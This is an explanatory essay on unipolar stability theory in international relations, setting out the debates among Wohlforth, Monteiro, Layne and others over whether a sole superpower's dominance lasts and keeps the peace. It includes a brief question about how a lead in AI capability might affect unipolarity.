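# Unipolar stability theory and whether an AI-enabled sole superpower would keep the peace

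## What unipolarity and stability mean

Unipolar stability theory is a group of arguments in international relations about how long one state can remain far stronger than all the rest, and how much war there is while it does. Few scholars had considered the subject before the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States without a rival. William Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that the new arrangement was both durable and peaceful. Nuno Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured* (2011), agreed that war between great powers had become impossible, but argued that a sole superpower would go on fighting weaker states that defied it. Much of the disagreement between these two, and between them and critics who deny that the world is still unipolar, comes from different definitions of "great power" and "stability".

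### Anarchy, polarity and the American position

In this literature, anarchy means the absence of any authority above states that can enforce rules on them, not disorder. A burglary victim can call the police, but a government facing invasion must rely on its own forces and whatever allies it can find. Treaties and international courts exist, but a strong state that ignores them faces only the consequences that other states choose to impose.

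Polarity is the number of great powers, or "poles", in an international system. Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2009), in *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*, use a long-standing definition of a pole as a state that has an especially large share of the resources states use to get their way and excels in all of them, from population, territory and raw materials to economic capacity, military strength and competent institutions. By their count, there were four or more poles before 1945 (multipolarity), two by about 1950 (bipolarity) and one by the 1990s. Real systems only approximate these types. For example, analysts argued throughout the Cold War about whether the Soviet Union had the full set of capabilities. A system is unipolar when one state, called the unipole, is unambiguously in a class of its own.

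The United States reached this position mainly because its rival collapsed. Moscow gave up control of its client states in Eastern Europe in 1989, and by the end of 1991 the Soviet Union no longer existed. The columnist Charles Krauthammer had already announced a "unipolar moment" in *Foreign Affairs*, meaning a period in which one superpower stood clearly above everyone else. The gap then widened as Russia's economic and military decline accelerated and Japan stagnated (Brooks and Wohlforth, *American Primacy in Perspective*, 2002). According to Ikenberry and colleagues, the United States accounted for over a quarter of world output and 46 percent of world military spending in 2006. Its military spending was about 4 percent of its national income, compared with nearly 10 percent in the peak years of the Cold War. Monteiro notes in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014) that Britain at the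 end of the nineteenth century tried to keep a fleet as strong as the next two combined, whereas the American fleet was larger than the other seventeen ocean-going fleets combined.

Krauthammer's word "moment" implied that unipolarity would not last, and for most of the 1990s specialists agreed. Kenneth Waltz, the leading theorist of the view that the distribution of power shapes how states behave, expected new great powers to emerge soon. Wohlforth argued against that consensus.

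### Unipolarity, hegemony and empire

Unipolarity describes how capabilities are distributed among states. It does not specify how the strongest state, the unipole, uses its capabilities or whether others obey it. An empire denies the states it rules legal equality and governs them directly or through intermediaries, whereas other states in a unipolar system remain sovereign and keep considerable freedom of action because the unipole's superiority is incomplete. The unipole cannot control everything everywhere, and other governments may care more than it does about a given issue. For example, North Korea built nuclear weapons despite American opposition.

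Monteiro defines a hegemon as a state so powerful that it controls the external behaviour of all others. Hierarchy would then have replaced anarchy, and he says his theory would no longer apply. No state has ever held that position over the whole world. On his reading of history, even unipolarity had no precedent before the end of the Cold War. Rome, Persia and China ruled empires. Napoleon's France never matched the British navy. The United States of 1945–49, despite its wealth and atomic monopoly, faced a Soviet army with the upper hand on the Eurasian landmass.

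Other writers use "hegemony" more loosely. Christopher Layne, in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), calls unipolarity the foundation of American hegemony, so in his usage the two existed together. He means the kind of American dominance familiar since 1991, which falls far short of control over every other state's foreign policy. Monteiro's stricter usage is more helpful here because it marks a point beyond which the arguments about unipolarity no longer apply.

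### Great, major and minor powers

Monteiro sorts states into three ranks by two military tests. The first is whether a state has "a plausible chance of avoiding defeat" in an all-out defensive war against the strongest state in the system. The second is whether it can also sustain military operations in at least one important region beyond its own, at a level similar to the strongest state's.

| Rank | Can defend itself against the strongest state | Can project force on a similar level | Members on Monteiro's list |
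|---|---|---|---|
| Great power | Yes | Yes | United States |
| Major power | Yes | No | China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, United Kingdom |
| Minor power | No | No | Everyone else, including Japan and Germany |

Monteiro defines the major powers as the nuclear-armed states other than the United States. This puts North Korea in the same category as China, and Japan in the same category as the Pacific island of Niue, although Monteiro himself estimates that Japan's and Niue's economies differ by six orders of magnitude. In a debate with Monteiro about the book in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 3* (Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues, 2015), the political scientist Jeffrey Taliaferro asked why a country whose economy was "in shambles" should outrank Germany and Japan, which have large economies, sizable armed forces and central roles in their regions. He added that Iran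 without a bomb was arguably better placed to project influence in the Persian Gulf than North Korea with one was in East Asia.

Monteiro conceded that the line was arbitrary. He had considered more elaborate schemes but dropped them because he wanted to study how one state's conventional superiority affects security in a nuclear world. For that purpose, what matters is whether a state can deter an attack, as North Korea can but Japan cannot on its own. He accepted that scholars studying other questions might add an economic threshold. He also pointed out that nuclear weapons are not part of the definition. They are the most convenient current sign that a state can defend itself, and new technology might someday make them obsolete or give non-nuclear states an equivalent.

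The defence is reasonable as long as the ranks are used only as he uses them, to predict which states are exposed to attack by the unipole. They don't measure wealth or influence, and they leave out the protection a state gets from its allies. Japan ranks as a minor power, but an attacker would have to take the United States into account.

### Does a great power need global reach?

Layne criticized the upper boundary, which keeps China out of the top rank. He prefers the traditional test, under which a great power is a state that can hold its own in a one-on-one war with another great power. In his view, Monteiro added the requirement of power projection to save his theory, since without it China would count as a great power and the world would no longer be unipolar. Layne also thought the requirement misclassified past great powers. Prussia and Habsburg Austria had no overseas reach in the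 eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, yet contemporaries accepted both as great powers. He argued that the Soviet Union acquired such reach only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, so Monteiro would have to say that the early Cold War was not bipolar.

Monteiro answered that definitions are neither right nor wrong, only more or less useful. He argued that after 1991, for the first time, one state could fight in almost any region without worrying about a military response from powers outside that region. During the scramble for Africa, Britain, France and Germany each had to consider what the others could do there. During the Cold War, the United States had to consider the Soviet Union when it made policy in the Middle East or Southeast Asia. When it invaded Afghanistan and Iraq in the early 2000s, it did not have to fear Chinese military intervention. A definition based only on self-defence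 misses this change.

Monteiro had some evidence that the Soviet Union could fight far from home. An American committee reported in 1949 that even after an American attack, Soviet forces could still advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. In 1956 Moscow threatened military retaliation against Britain, France and Israel over their invasion of Egypt. This evidence only partly answers Layne's objection, because all three regions in the 1949 report lay next to territory that Soviet troops already held. The report is therefore better evidence that the Soviet Union had a huge land army and several neighbours than that it could fight far from home. Prussia and Austria seem even harder to fit into Monteiro's definition, though a definition built for the nuclear age may not need to classify eighteenth-century monarchies correctly.

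Layne's test also implies that if a survivable nuclear arsenal is enough for self-defence, and self-defence is enough to make a state a great power, then Russia was a great power throughout the 1990s and the world was never unipolar. Yet Layne was among the first to write about unipolarity, in 1993. He avoids this difficulty by giving weight to economic growth and conduct: China was getting richer, arming, and competing for dominance in East Asia, as rising great powers have done before. Monteiro treats a large economy as necessary but not sufficient for great-power status. He says that even if the United States withdrew from East Asia entirely, the world would remain unipolar as long as China could not fight a prolonged campaign in some other region.

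Both men can be right about different questions. Monteiro's definition is well suited to asking whom a superpower is free to attack. It is poorly suited to judging the danger of war between the United States and China over Taiwan, where China's inability to operate in Africa or the Caribbean hardly matters. It also makes the familiar claim that unipolarity rules out war between great powers true by definition, since the system has only one great power. Under Monteiro's labels, a war between the United States and China would be a war between a great power and a major power. The claim has content only if it means that the unipole and the major powers will not fight each other either, and that requires an argument about incentives, which Wohlforth tried to supply.

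### Two meanings of stability

Scholars have defined "stability" in different ways. In a 1964 article on the bipolar world of the Cold War, Waltz called a system stable if it was durable and adjustment within it was peaceful. By 1979 he had dropped peace and kept only durability, and in 1993 he said that conflating the two had been an error. Wohlforth modelled his 1999 article on Waltz's 1964 one and again used the word to mean both. Given these competing usages, Monteiro avoids the term and writes separately about durability and peacefulness.

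Distinguishing durability from peace is useful because a distribution of power can have one without the other. It might last for a century with constant fighting, or end within a decade without any. Wohlforth holds that unipolarity is both durable and peaceful. Monteiro thinks it can last, given nuclear weapons and a careful unipole, but is not peaceful. Layne, who expected it to end soon, agrees with Monteiro that it is not peaceful.

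"Peaceful" also needs care. Monteiro identifies routes to war that he thinks are characteristic of unipolarity, some pitting the unipole against weaker states and others leading weaker states to fight one another. He does not try to show that unipolar systems are more violent than bipolar or multipolar ones, so a reader could accept every one of those routes and still believe that fewer people die in war with a single superpower than did in the world of 1914 or 1939.

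### Balancing and accommodation

How long a unipole keeps its position depends partly on how other states respond to it. Balance-of-power theory predicts that they will balance, building up power to offset the stronger state's. They can do this internally, through their own arms and the economy behind them, or externally, through alliances (Waltz 2000). Some scholars, puzzled that neither seemed to be happening on any scale against the United States, proposed a third category called soft balancing, which is obstruction by diplomatic, institutional or economic means, well short of an arms race or a military alliance. The idea gained ground during the disputes over the Iraq war of 2003.

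Scholars dispute whether soft balancing counts as balancing. Layne cautions that, for any kind of balancing, trying to offset a stronger state is different from succeeding. The absence of a second superpower by 2006 therefore did not prove that no state was trying to become one.

The alternative to balancing is accommodation, in which a state accepts the unipole's preferences to avoid conflict with it. Wohlforth's nearest term is "bandwagoning", and he expects second-tier states to do it for as long as balancing remains prohibitively expensive. Monteiro is more interested in the states that refuse. He calls a minor power that resists the unipole "recalcitrant", and Iraq under Saddam Hussein was one. (He also writes of the unipole "accommodating" the economic growth of rising powers, which is a policy of the strong towards the weak.)

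One state might gain a large lead over the others in the capability of its AI systems, the computing power behind them and how it uses them. A large enough lead could strengthen the United States as the existing unipole or make China the new one. It might also take either country beyond unipolarity into hegemony, where Wohlforth's reasons for expecting peace and Monteiro's reasons for expecting war might not hold.

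## Why a large power gap should prevent great-power war

In 1999, Wohlforth made three claims about states' incentives to explain why US dominance would favor peace. First, no state could build its policy around defeating the United States, so none would compete with it to lead the international system. Second, the United States had the means and motive to calm rivalries among the next most powerful states. Third, those states stood to gain more by siding with it than by opposing it. Any of these claims can fail while the others hold, and only the first follows directly from the size of the power gap.

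In *从霸权稳定论到单极稳定论* ("From Hegemonic Stability Theory to Unipolar Stability Theory"), Wang Yiwei and Tang Xiaosong (2000) traced the argument to two older theories. In hegemonic theory, a clear lead for one state should end contests over who leads. In Waltz's version of balance-of-power theory, great powers compete less dangerously when there are fewer of them. Wohlforth extended Waltz's reasoning to argue that if two poles are safer than five, one should be safest of all. Waltz had treated two as the smallest possible number, as Monteiro points out, so Wohlforth was applying the theory to a case Waltz had left out.

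The states Wohlforth had in mind just below the United States were China, Russia, Japan, Germany, France and Britain. We can call them "second-rank states." They differ from Monteiro's major powers, which don't include Japan or Germany.

### A lead too large to challenge

Wohlforth wrote in 1999 that no state was likely to rival the United States in any of the main elements of power for many decades. He developed this comparison in a chapter of Ikenberry's edited volume *America Unrivaled* (2002). Of the seven most powerful states' combined totals, the United States accounted for 43 percent of economic output, 40 percent of high-technology production, half of research and development, 55 percent of military spending and 80 percent of military research and development. In 2000 it spent $281 billion on defence (in 1998 prices), while Russia, the next largest spender, spent about $44 billion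 and China about $23 billion.

Earlier leaders had been strong in some respects and weak in others. Victorian Britain had the leading navy and the most trade, but Brooks and Wohlforth note that France and Russia both had more soldiers and spent more on their armed forces. In the early 1870s Britain produced 24 percent of the combined output of the six leading powers. The United States produced about as much, and Russia and Germany were not far behind. Total output probably understates Britain's lead in industry, since it includes Russian grain as well as British steel, but American and German industry had caught up by the end of the century.

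The size of the lead matters because ambitious states have challenged leading states they thought they could displace. Brooks and Wohlforth cite Germany's challenge to Britain, which they hold responsible for the First World War, and the Soviet challenge to the United States, which produced the Cold War. After 1991 no government had a realistic hope of succeeding in such a contest. The argument holds even if Chinese and Russian leaders disliked American leadership, as long as they saw that trying to overturn it by force would fail.

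This claim rules out only policies that require beating the United States in a war or a long rivalry. A government might still start a war because it expected the United States to stay out, or because it hoped to seize something close to home before American forces could arrive.

Nuclear weapons are also a competing explanation for the absence of great-power war. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided war with each other for four decades when neither had a commanding lead. Wohlforth acknowledged in 2002 that scholars had credited nuclear deterrence, democracy and globalization with the absence of balancing against the United States. He deliberately set all three aside and analysed the world as if only the distribution of material resources had changed since the eighteenth century. This is a fair test of whether the power gap could have been enough by itself, but it cannot show that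 the gap, rather than nuclear weapons, restrained Moscow and Beijing.

### Why it helps to know who would win

A large gap should also prevent some wars that nobody planned. Wars are expensive, so two governments that agreed on how a war would end could usually find a settlement that both preferred to fighting. They sometimes fail to because they disagree about their relative strength, which is less likely when the gap is large.

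Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 units to each. A war would cost each side 10, and the winner would take everything. If both put the stronger state's chance of winning at 60 percent, it expects 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and the weaker state expects 40 − 10 = 30. Any settlement that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than war would. Now suppose the stronger state puts its own chances at 70 percent, while the weaker one thinks they are only 40 percent. The stronger state will hold out for at least 60, but the weaker one will concede no more than 50, and there is no settlement that both will accept. In general, if *p*ₛ and *p*ᵥ are the stronger and weaker sides' estimates of the stronger side's chance of winning, a settlement exists only when

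*p*ₛ − *p*ᵥ ≤ (combined cost of war) ÷ (value of the prize).

In the example the right-hand side is 0.2. The estimates in the second case differ by 0.3, which is too much.

When one side is overwhelmingly stronger, there is little room for honest disagreement about who would win. One government may put the leader's chances at 98 percent and the other at 90, but that gap of 8 percentage points is small enough to leave room for a settlement. Wang and Tang report a similar argument in the 1999 article, that the clearer the distribution of power, the less likely other states are to test it through arms races or crises. A sole superpower also makes alliances easier to predict. In 1914 the German government had to guess whether Britain would fight, and the answer affected who would win. When one state is so far ahead, only an alliance with that state could decide a war.

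Brooks and Wohlforth concluded in 2002 that misperception and rivalry for leadership were no longer causes of great-power war. This goes too far in the case of misperception. A government can know that the United States would win a war without knowing whether it would fight one, and the two sides can disagree about that as badly as they can about military strength. Agreement about strength also helps little when the weaker side expects the stronger one to break the bargain later, which is a large part of Monteiro's explanation for wars against minor powers. Certainty about who would win removes one important cause of war, but not the others. It does not make the settlement fair either, since the state with the better army in the example gets most of what is in dispute.

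### Calming the second rank

China and Japan could still fight each other even if no one can challenge the United States. Wohlforth argued that the United States would prevent this through its alliances and other security institutions. An American promise to defend Japan deters attacks on Japan. It also spares Japan from building the forces it would need to defend itself alone, which would alarm China and the Koreas. The spending figures in Ikenberry's volume are consistent with this. In the second half of the 1990s, Japan spent about 1 percent of its output on defence and Germany about 1.5 percent, although both could have afforded much more. If a quarrel broke out anyway, the United States could decide it by picking a side, after which, Wohlforth wrote, "there can be little doubt about which party will prevail".

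None of this works unless the United States stays involved, as Wohlforth recognized in 1999. He wrote that its power advantages mattered only to the extent that it was engaged. In the journal's summary of his article, the principal threat to the arrangement is American failure to stay involved. He also advised policymakers that doing too little was more dangerous than doing too much. But he thought the United States was likely to stay engaged in relations among the second-rank states, because a leader in its position had good reason to do so.

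By 2002 he was more cautious, arguing that the distribution of power allowed the United States to stay engaged in Europe, Asia and the Middle East, and created plenty of demand for it to do so, but did not require it. He added that engagement might be hard to sustain because no great power threatened the United States itself. This is awkward for the theory, because the same gap that ends rivalry for leadership also weakens the leader's reasons for protecting other states.

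Monteiro (2011) argued that Wohlforth had assumed a unipole would pursue defensive dominance, meaning it would stay engaged to preserve the status quo. It might instead try to revise the status quo in its favour, or leave other regions alone. Wohlforth conceded in *Article Review 17* (2012), his review of Monteiro's article, that his argument had been incomplete. The power gap made it very unlikely that anyone would challenge or balance against the United States, but it did not fully explain why there was so little conflict among the major powers. A full explanation also had to include the unipole's choice to provide security in the regions that mattered most.

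Given this concession, anyone who wants to predict peace among the second-rank states has to predict American policy, and the distribution of power is not much help with that. Shares of world output usually shift over decades, but a government can drop a commitment to defend Japan or Germany after one election.

Some critics doubt that engagement achieves much even while it lasts. *Security Threats in Contemporary World Politics*, a Cato Institute reply to Brooks, Ikenberry and Wohlforth's later defence of American primacy, argues that no single state is likely to dominate Europe and Asia whatever the United States does. On this view, American alliances will probably fail to prevent war where it is most likely, and they are unnecessary in most other places. If so, Japan and Germany might have stayed quiet after 1991 without American protection. It is hard to tell, since the United States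 never withdrew it from either country.

Wang and Tang objected on political grounds. They argued that the theory was dangerous because, if unipolarity is stable, any means of preserving it, including war, would count as serving stability. A theory can explain peace without justifying whatever the dominant state does to keep it. But Wohlforth combined his explanation with advice to err on the side of doing more, and a reader in Shanghai a year after the Kosovo war could understandably connect the two.

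### Siding with the leader

Wohlforth's remaining claim, that second-rank states would accommodate the United States, rests on the price of the alternative. A government that opposes the leader has to pay for arms or allies, gives up the benefits of cooperation and draws American hostility, all for a project that will probably fail. In his 2002 chapter he described this as a threshold. Below some level of concentration, a leader that grows stronger gives others more reason to resist. Above it, further growth makes resistance more hopeless and so less likely. Standard balance-of-power theory has no such turning point. (Geography and the difficulty of organizing a coalition affect where the threshold lies.)

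The record of the 1990s supports a weaker version of this claim. Most of the second-rank states cut their military spending after the Cold War, which suggests they were not preparing to resist the United States. But not all of them took its side. Russia and China announced a "strategic partnership" and complained about American dominance, though Russia then cooperated closely with the United States after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. In 2002 Wohlforth used looser wording than before and expected "some form of engagement" with the United States, which describes Russian and Chinese behaviour in the period better than "bandwagoning" does.

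### Fights over status

Wohlforth's 2009 paper, *Unipolarity, Status Competition, and Great Power War*, added an argument that does not depend on security or wealth. It disputed most scholars' assumptions that governments mainly pursue tangible goods and that their satisfaction with the international order has little to do with how power is distributed. People care strongly about their rank for its own sake, not just for what it brings them. If this also holds for the people who run states, an unclear ranking should be more dangerous than a clear one. No state can plausibly claim to be the equal of one that is far ahead. But when several states are about equally strong, each has some basis for claiming a higher place than the others will grant it, and a confrontation may be the only way to settle the dispute.

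A large power gap does more to prevent war if the leader is ahead in everything. Wohlforth observed in 2002 that states try to raise the prestige of whatever they are good at. If the leader has the best navy but a modest army, a rival with a large army can insist that armies are what make a country great. After 1991, the United States gave its rivals few chances to make such a claim.

His historical evidence includes the long contest for status between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the Crimean War of 1853–56, which grew out of a quarrel between Russia and France over who should protect Christians and their holy places in the Ottoman Empire. Other governments still resented American dominance after 1991, and the French foreign minister Hubert Védrine said in 1999 that nothing in modern history compared with it. But unlike the earlier rivals, they mostly limited themselves to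 what Wohlforth called "prestige balancing", gestures that required little sacrifice and put some political distance between themselves and Washington.

The argument is plausible but very hard to test. Wohlforth admitted that in practice states pursue status in complicated combinations with other aims, and Monteiro thinks this makes a conclusive test difficult or even impossible. Wohlforth's article later reappeared in a book edited by Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2012), with an acknowledgement that many scholars question whether unipolarity causes peace among major powers or merely coincided with it.

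The theory also has trouble explaining peace among the second-rank powers. According to the figures in Wohlforth's 2002 chapter, Russia spent $44 billion on defence in 2000, France $40 billion, Japan $38 billion, Britain $36 billion and Germany $33 billion. By his own logic, states so closely matched should have had many disputes about their relative standing, yet they did not fight over it. A clear gap at the top might explain why none of them contested first place, but something else must have kept the peace among them, possibly American protection, nuclear weapons or shared democratic government.

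### Which wars the argument covers

Wohlforth wrote that his argument "applies with less force" to competition between regional powers, and to quarrels between a second-tier state and a lesser one that had no close ties to the United States. He never claimed that unipolarity would end war in general. Monteiro sorted possible wars by the rank of the states fighting them, and a simplified version of his list shows how much of the argument depends on each claim.

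| War between | What Wohlforth's argument implies | What the prediction depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Two great powers | Impossible | The definition of unipolarity |
| The unipole and a second-rank state | Very unlikely | The power gap |
| Two second-rank states | Unlikely | The unipole staying engaged |
| The unipole and a weaker state | Unlikely | Resistance costing every weaker state too much |
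| Weaker states, or a second-rank state and a weaker one | Little, unless the unipole has close ties to one of them | The unipole's interest in the dispute |

Monteiro accepts the first two predictions, and he accepts the one about second-rank states on condition that the unipole stays engaged. He rejects the prediction about the unipole and weaker states because some weaker states lose much less by resisting than others do. He compares the argument to a mistake people made during the Cold War, when they concluded that the system was peaceful because a Soviet-American war was unlikely. They overlooked the wars in which a superpower fought a smaller country or smaller countries fought each other. Wohlforth replied that no system is free of war and that the period since 1990 compares well with any other. Their disagreement depends on how one counts wars.

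### Ikenberry's explanation

G. John Ikenberry agrees that the second-rank states have been at peace with the United States and with one another, but he credits the way the United States used its power. After 1945 it built a dense set of alliances and economic institutions and accepted limits on its freedom of action within them. The weaker members gained a voice in American decisions and some assurance that the United States would neither dominate nor abandon them. American democracy helped, because it was open enough for foreign governments to see decisions coming and lobby against them. In return, the weaker members accepted American leadership and had less reason to build up power against it.

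Wohlforth treats institutions as tools of a powerful state, about as strong as the state behind them, while Ikenberry thinks they restrain that state, whose power would otherwise frighten others. The two therefore disagree about what should happen when a unipole stops behaving well. Ikenberry would expect other states to begin to distance themselves from it, but Wohlforth would expect little more than complaints as long as the power gap remained.

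The George W. Bush administration was a partial test. In its first months it abandoned several treaties, including the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and the International Criminal Court, and in 2003 it invaded Iraq over the objections of France and Germany. Brooks and Wohlforth had planned a paper arguing that international relations theories other than realism gave the United States strong reasons to show more restraint. In the preface to *World Out of Balance* (2008), they recall that they never finished it because they kept finding that the theories did not have the implications scholars claimed, or that there was little evidence of the supposed constraints. No military coalition formed against the United States in those years. This favours Wohlforth, though not decisively, because NATO and the alliance with Japan survived the quarrel over Iraq, and Ikenberry could argue that half a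 century of restraint had earned the United States enough trust to withstand a few bad years.

The timing of peace among the American allies favours Ikenberry's explanation. As Monteiro notes, the institutions Ikenberry describes date from the beginning of the Cold War. France, Germany and Japan were already at peace with one another decades before the world became unipolar in 1991, so the power gap cannot explain that peace. But Russia and China were outside the main American alliances, so membership cannot explain why they avoided a military challenge in the 1990s. Wohlforth acknowledged in 2002 that different explanations might be right for different regions, and that the evidence could not yet separate them because too many causes would have led to the same result. He thought an American withdrawal from Europe or Asia would be a real test. If an arms race between Japan and China followed,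 it would support his view.

A large power gap should discourage challengers whichever country is ahead, but Ikenberry's explanation depends on the institutions and habits of the United States. If China were the unipole, it would have to earn the same trust through its own institutions.

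## Why no coalition formed against American primacy

Waltz and Layne expected other states to balance against the United States, which Wohlforth thought they would find too costly. In 1993 Waltz still described the world as bipolar in an altered form, but he thought Japan and Germany would become great powers again and make it multipolar. Layne argued in the same year that new great powers would soon rise to offset American strength. They reasoned that a state without a rival can do as it likes. Other states cannot count on it to behave well, so they balance against it until they are strong enough to resist. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, quote Waltz's view that hegemony had led to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". In 2000 Waltz still called the state of international politics "unnatural".

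By 2006 there was no military coalition against the United States, and Layne admitted that both predictions had been wrong. He and Waltz had underestimated how much other states could gain by siding with the United States. They had also overlooked the domestic problems of Russia, China, Germany and Japan, the countries most able to oppose it, and how much harder it is to resist a state that is already dominant than one that is still rising. Layne kept the theory but said it could predict only that a balance would eventually form, not when. Without a date, that prediction is very hard to disprove. The particular obstacles that scholars have proposed are easier to judge, since each should hold back some states more than others.

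### Cost and free-riding

Wohlforth's own explanation was the cost of catching up with the leader. That is a good explanation of why nobody has tried to replace the United States worldwide, but a weaker one of why a state would leave American forces unchallenged close to home. Matching the American navy in every ocean would take decades, while keeping it away from one stretch of coast takes missiles, submarines and aircraft based at home, which are far cheaper. Brooks and Wohlforth (2023), in *The Myth of Multipolarity*, acknowledge that China has made the area near its shores "fiercely contested", although they think the world is still unipolar.

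States could share the burden of restraining the leader by forming a coalition, but each would prefer the others to carry it. Suppose that success would be worth 20 units to each of six states, and that each state that joins gives up 3 units and raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points. Each state that joins then produces an expected gain of 6 × 0.1 × 20 = 12 units for the group, four times what it gives up. But its own share of that gain is only 0.1 × 20 = 2 units, so it does better to stay out. In general, if *n* states each value success at *v*, and a contributor gives up *c* to raise the chance of success by *d*, the contribution benefits the group when *ndv* > *c* but benefits the contributor only when *dv* > *c*.

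The leader can make this worse by punishing whoever joins first. In Layne's summary of the argument, a coalition needs a "magnet", a member strong enough to protect the others from reprisals while they organize. No state was strong enough to do that after 1991.

Free-riding can delay a coalition for a long time, but it has not always prevented one. Britain and Russia were also tempted to let others fight Napoleon, but they eventually fought him together. Free-riding is also a problem only for alliances. A country large enough to offset the leader with its own arms doesn't have to persuade anyone else to contribute, and it keeps most of the benefit. So free-riding might explain why France and Germany did not organize a coalition, but it gives China no reason to refrain from arming.

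### An ocean away

Water separates the United States from the other major military powers, most of which are close to one another. Stephen Walt, a political scientist at Harvard, argued that they therefore worry more about each other than about the United States. A Japanese government with a limited defence budget will prepare for trouble with China and want American help. Every state that makes this choice leaves one fewer candidate for a coalition against the United States. Jack Levy argued similarly that nineteenth-century Britain had less ability and less reason than a continental power to impose its will on continental states.

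Layne replied that American power is not really offshore, because the United States keeps forces in Europe, in the Persian Gulf and close to China. He added that states have put aside their quarrels when one of them threatened to dominate the rest, as Britain did with Russia against Napoleon, with France and Russia against Germany before 1914, and with the Soviet Union against Germany in 1941. But each of these coalitions opposed a land power in the middle of Europe whose army could march into its neighbours' territory, so they fit the geographical argument at least as well as Layne's.

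His point about the Cold War is more persuasive. Western Europeans accepted American dominance partly because they feared the Soviet Union more, and that fear was gone after 1991. Geography can explain why Japan, with China next door, kept its American alliance, but it cannot easily explain why France, which had no threatening neighbour in the 1990s, did not arm against the United States.

### Power or threat

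Walt argued more broadly that states balance against threats, not simply against power. He measured a threat by a state's total resources, its distance, its capacity to attack and how aggressive its intentions seem. On this view, other major powers tolerated American superiority because they did not think the United States wanted to conquer them. Lieber and Alexander, writing in 2005, thought that these states together had enough resources to form a military coalition but no motive, because the United States directed its hostility at terrorist groups and at states such as Iran, North Korea and Syria.

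Layne objected that the first three of Walt's measures are closely related to military power, so it is hard to tell whether past coalitions were responding to power or to threat. He also thought that relying on intentions is unusually risky in a unipolar world, because a government that misjudges the only great power can't ask another one for help. A new president can change American intentions quickly, but other countries would need years to build an army in response.

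This is a good reason for other states to be nervous, but it predicts more balancing than occurred. Layne himself thought the 2003 invasion of Iraq had destroyed much of the world's belief that the United States wanted to preserve the status quo. If raw power or alarming behaviour alone were enough to create a military coalition, one should have formed after 2003. Walt could at least answer that invading Iraq did not make an invasion of France or Russia more likely.

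### Monteiro's conditions for durability

Most of the major powers also had nuclear weapons that could survive an attack and be used to retaliate, so nobody could safely try to conquer them. Monteiro built his theory of durability on this fact and restated it in the 2015 roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues. He assumed that states act rationally and want survival first and then wealth, which they need to remain viable in the long run.

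Without nuclear weapons, a state is most likely to survive if it and its allies can match the strongest army, so they keep building until they do, and no state's lead in conventional forces can last. Nuclear weapons change this because any war between two states that can both retaliate carries some risk of going nuclear. A state with a modest army and a secure arsenal is therefore safe from conquest. It already has the security that balancing is meant to provide, so it does not need to match the unipole's conventional forces.

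Monteiro argued that a unipole's conventional superiority can last only if the unipole accommodates the economic growth of rising major powers and upholds the status quo in their regions. He called this combination "defensive accommodation". Any other policy gives nuclear-armed states a reason to build up conventional forces too.

| What the unipole does | Why it matters to a nuclear-armed major power | Expected response |
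|---|---|---|
| Accommodates its growth and upholds the regional status quo | Its survival is safe now and later | No need for more conventional balancing |
| Tries to contain its growth | Its long-term survival is in doubt | Balancing against the unipole |
| Revises the regional status quo in the unipole's favour | Its survival is in doubt sooner | Balancing against the unipole |
| Disengages from the region | It has to provide for its security against its neighbours | Regional arms races that also narrow the unipole's lead |

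The unipole chooses a strategy by comparing its benefits with two kinds of costs. "Conflict costs" come from the wars the strategy is likely to cause, and "competition costs" come from the new rivals it is likely to create. Monteiro used this distinction to explain why the United States could revise the status quo in the Middle East after 2001 without provoking a rival there. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq were expensive, but no Middle Eastern country had an economy large enough to become a great power.

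Monteiro's main evidence was China, whose economy by 2015 was larger, relative to the American one, than the Soviet economy had been at any time in the Cold War. Yet China had remained a regional military power with a limited nuclear arsenal. He argued that this was because the United States had let China grow and had not tried to change the status quo in East Asia.

Layne thought Monteiro's theory contradicted itself. If nuclear weapons protect China when the United States behaves well, they also protect it when the United States behaves badly, so American behavior should not change China's need for a large navy. Monteiro answered that containment makes peace itself dangerous for the contained state, which grows relatively weaker every year and so has reason to accept the risks of an arms race. His answer is plausible for containment, since a state that falls far enough behind might eventually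 struggle to keep its nuclear forces secure. It is less clear why a change in the regional status quo, such as a new American base near China, would threaten the survival of a country that can still retaliate.

### Beckley's objection and the Chinese build-up

Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, rejected the assumption that states stop seeking more once they are safe. He argued in the same roundtable that ambitions usually grow with resources and that China wanted to change several features of the status quo, including Taiwan's position, China's disputed borders and the American alliances along its coast. A defensive American posture would not satisfy China, because it also objected to American forces in East Asia.

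He also argued that nuclear weapons can give a state more reason to prepare for conventional war, because a short one looks safer if both sides are confident that it won't become nuclear. Monteiro had stressed that China's military spending stayed at about 2 percent of output for decades. Beckley replied that spending still grows quickly when it is a constant share of a fast-growing economy. China's defence budget had risen by 170 percent in ten years, and the United States had spent only 1 percent of its output on the military when it expelled its rivals from the Western Hemisphere in the late nineteenth century.

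Monteiro thought China's military build-up was meant to keep American forces away from its coast, not to fight on other continents, so by his definition it did not threaten unipolarity. Beckley saw regional and global military power as connected, because China could send forces elsewhere much more easily if it dominated Asia.

Since then the United States has stopped meeting at least one of Monteiro's conditions. *The Multipolar Delusion* (Mohan, 2026, in *Foreign Affairs*) describes a decade of American economic and technology sanctions on China, including curbs on Chinese companies' access to American chips. President Trump added across-the-board tariffs on imports from most countries in April 2025. China later won a truce in the tariff war but could not get many of the older restrictions lifted. Monteiro's theory implies that China would respond to such a policy by building up conventional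 forces against the United States.

The record up to early 2026 is mixed. China has kept building up forces to counter the United States along the "first island chain", which runs from Japan to the Philippines. By the estimate Mohan gives, its nuclear arsenal has roughly tripled since 2020. But China still lacks the bases, supply networks and alliances it would need to fight far from home.

The timing favours Beckley's account, since much of the conventional build-up came before 2015, when Monteiro thought the United States was accommodating China. The growth of the arsenal also fits poorly with Monteiro's view that a small one was enough for security. But China still has no global military reach, as he predicted for a China that felt safe. It may need more time, as carrier fleets and overseas bases take decades to build. The restrictions are also limited containment, because the two countries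 still trade on a large scale and Mohan attributes China's slowing growth to demography and state-owned enterprises.

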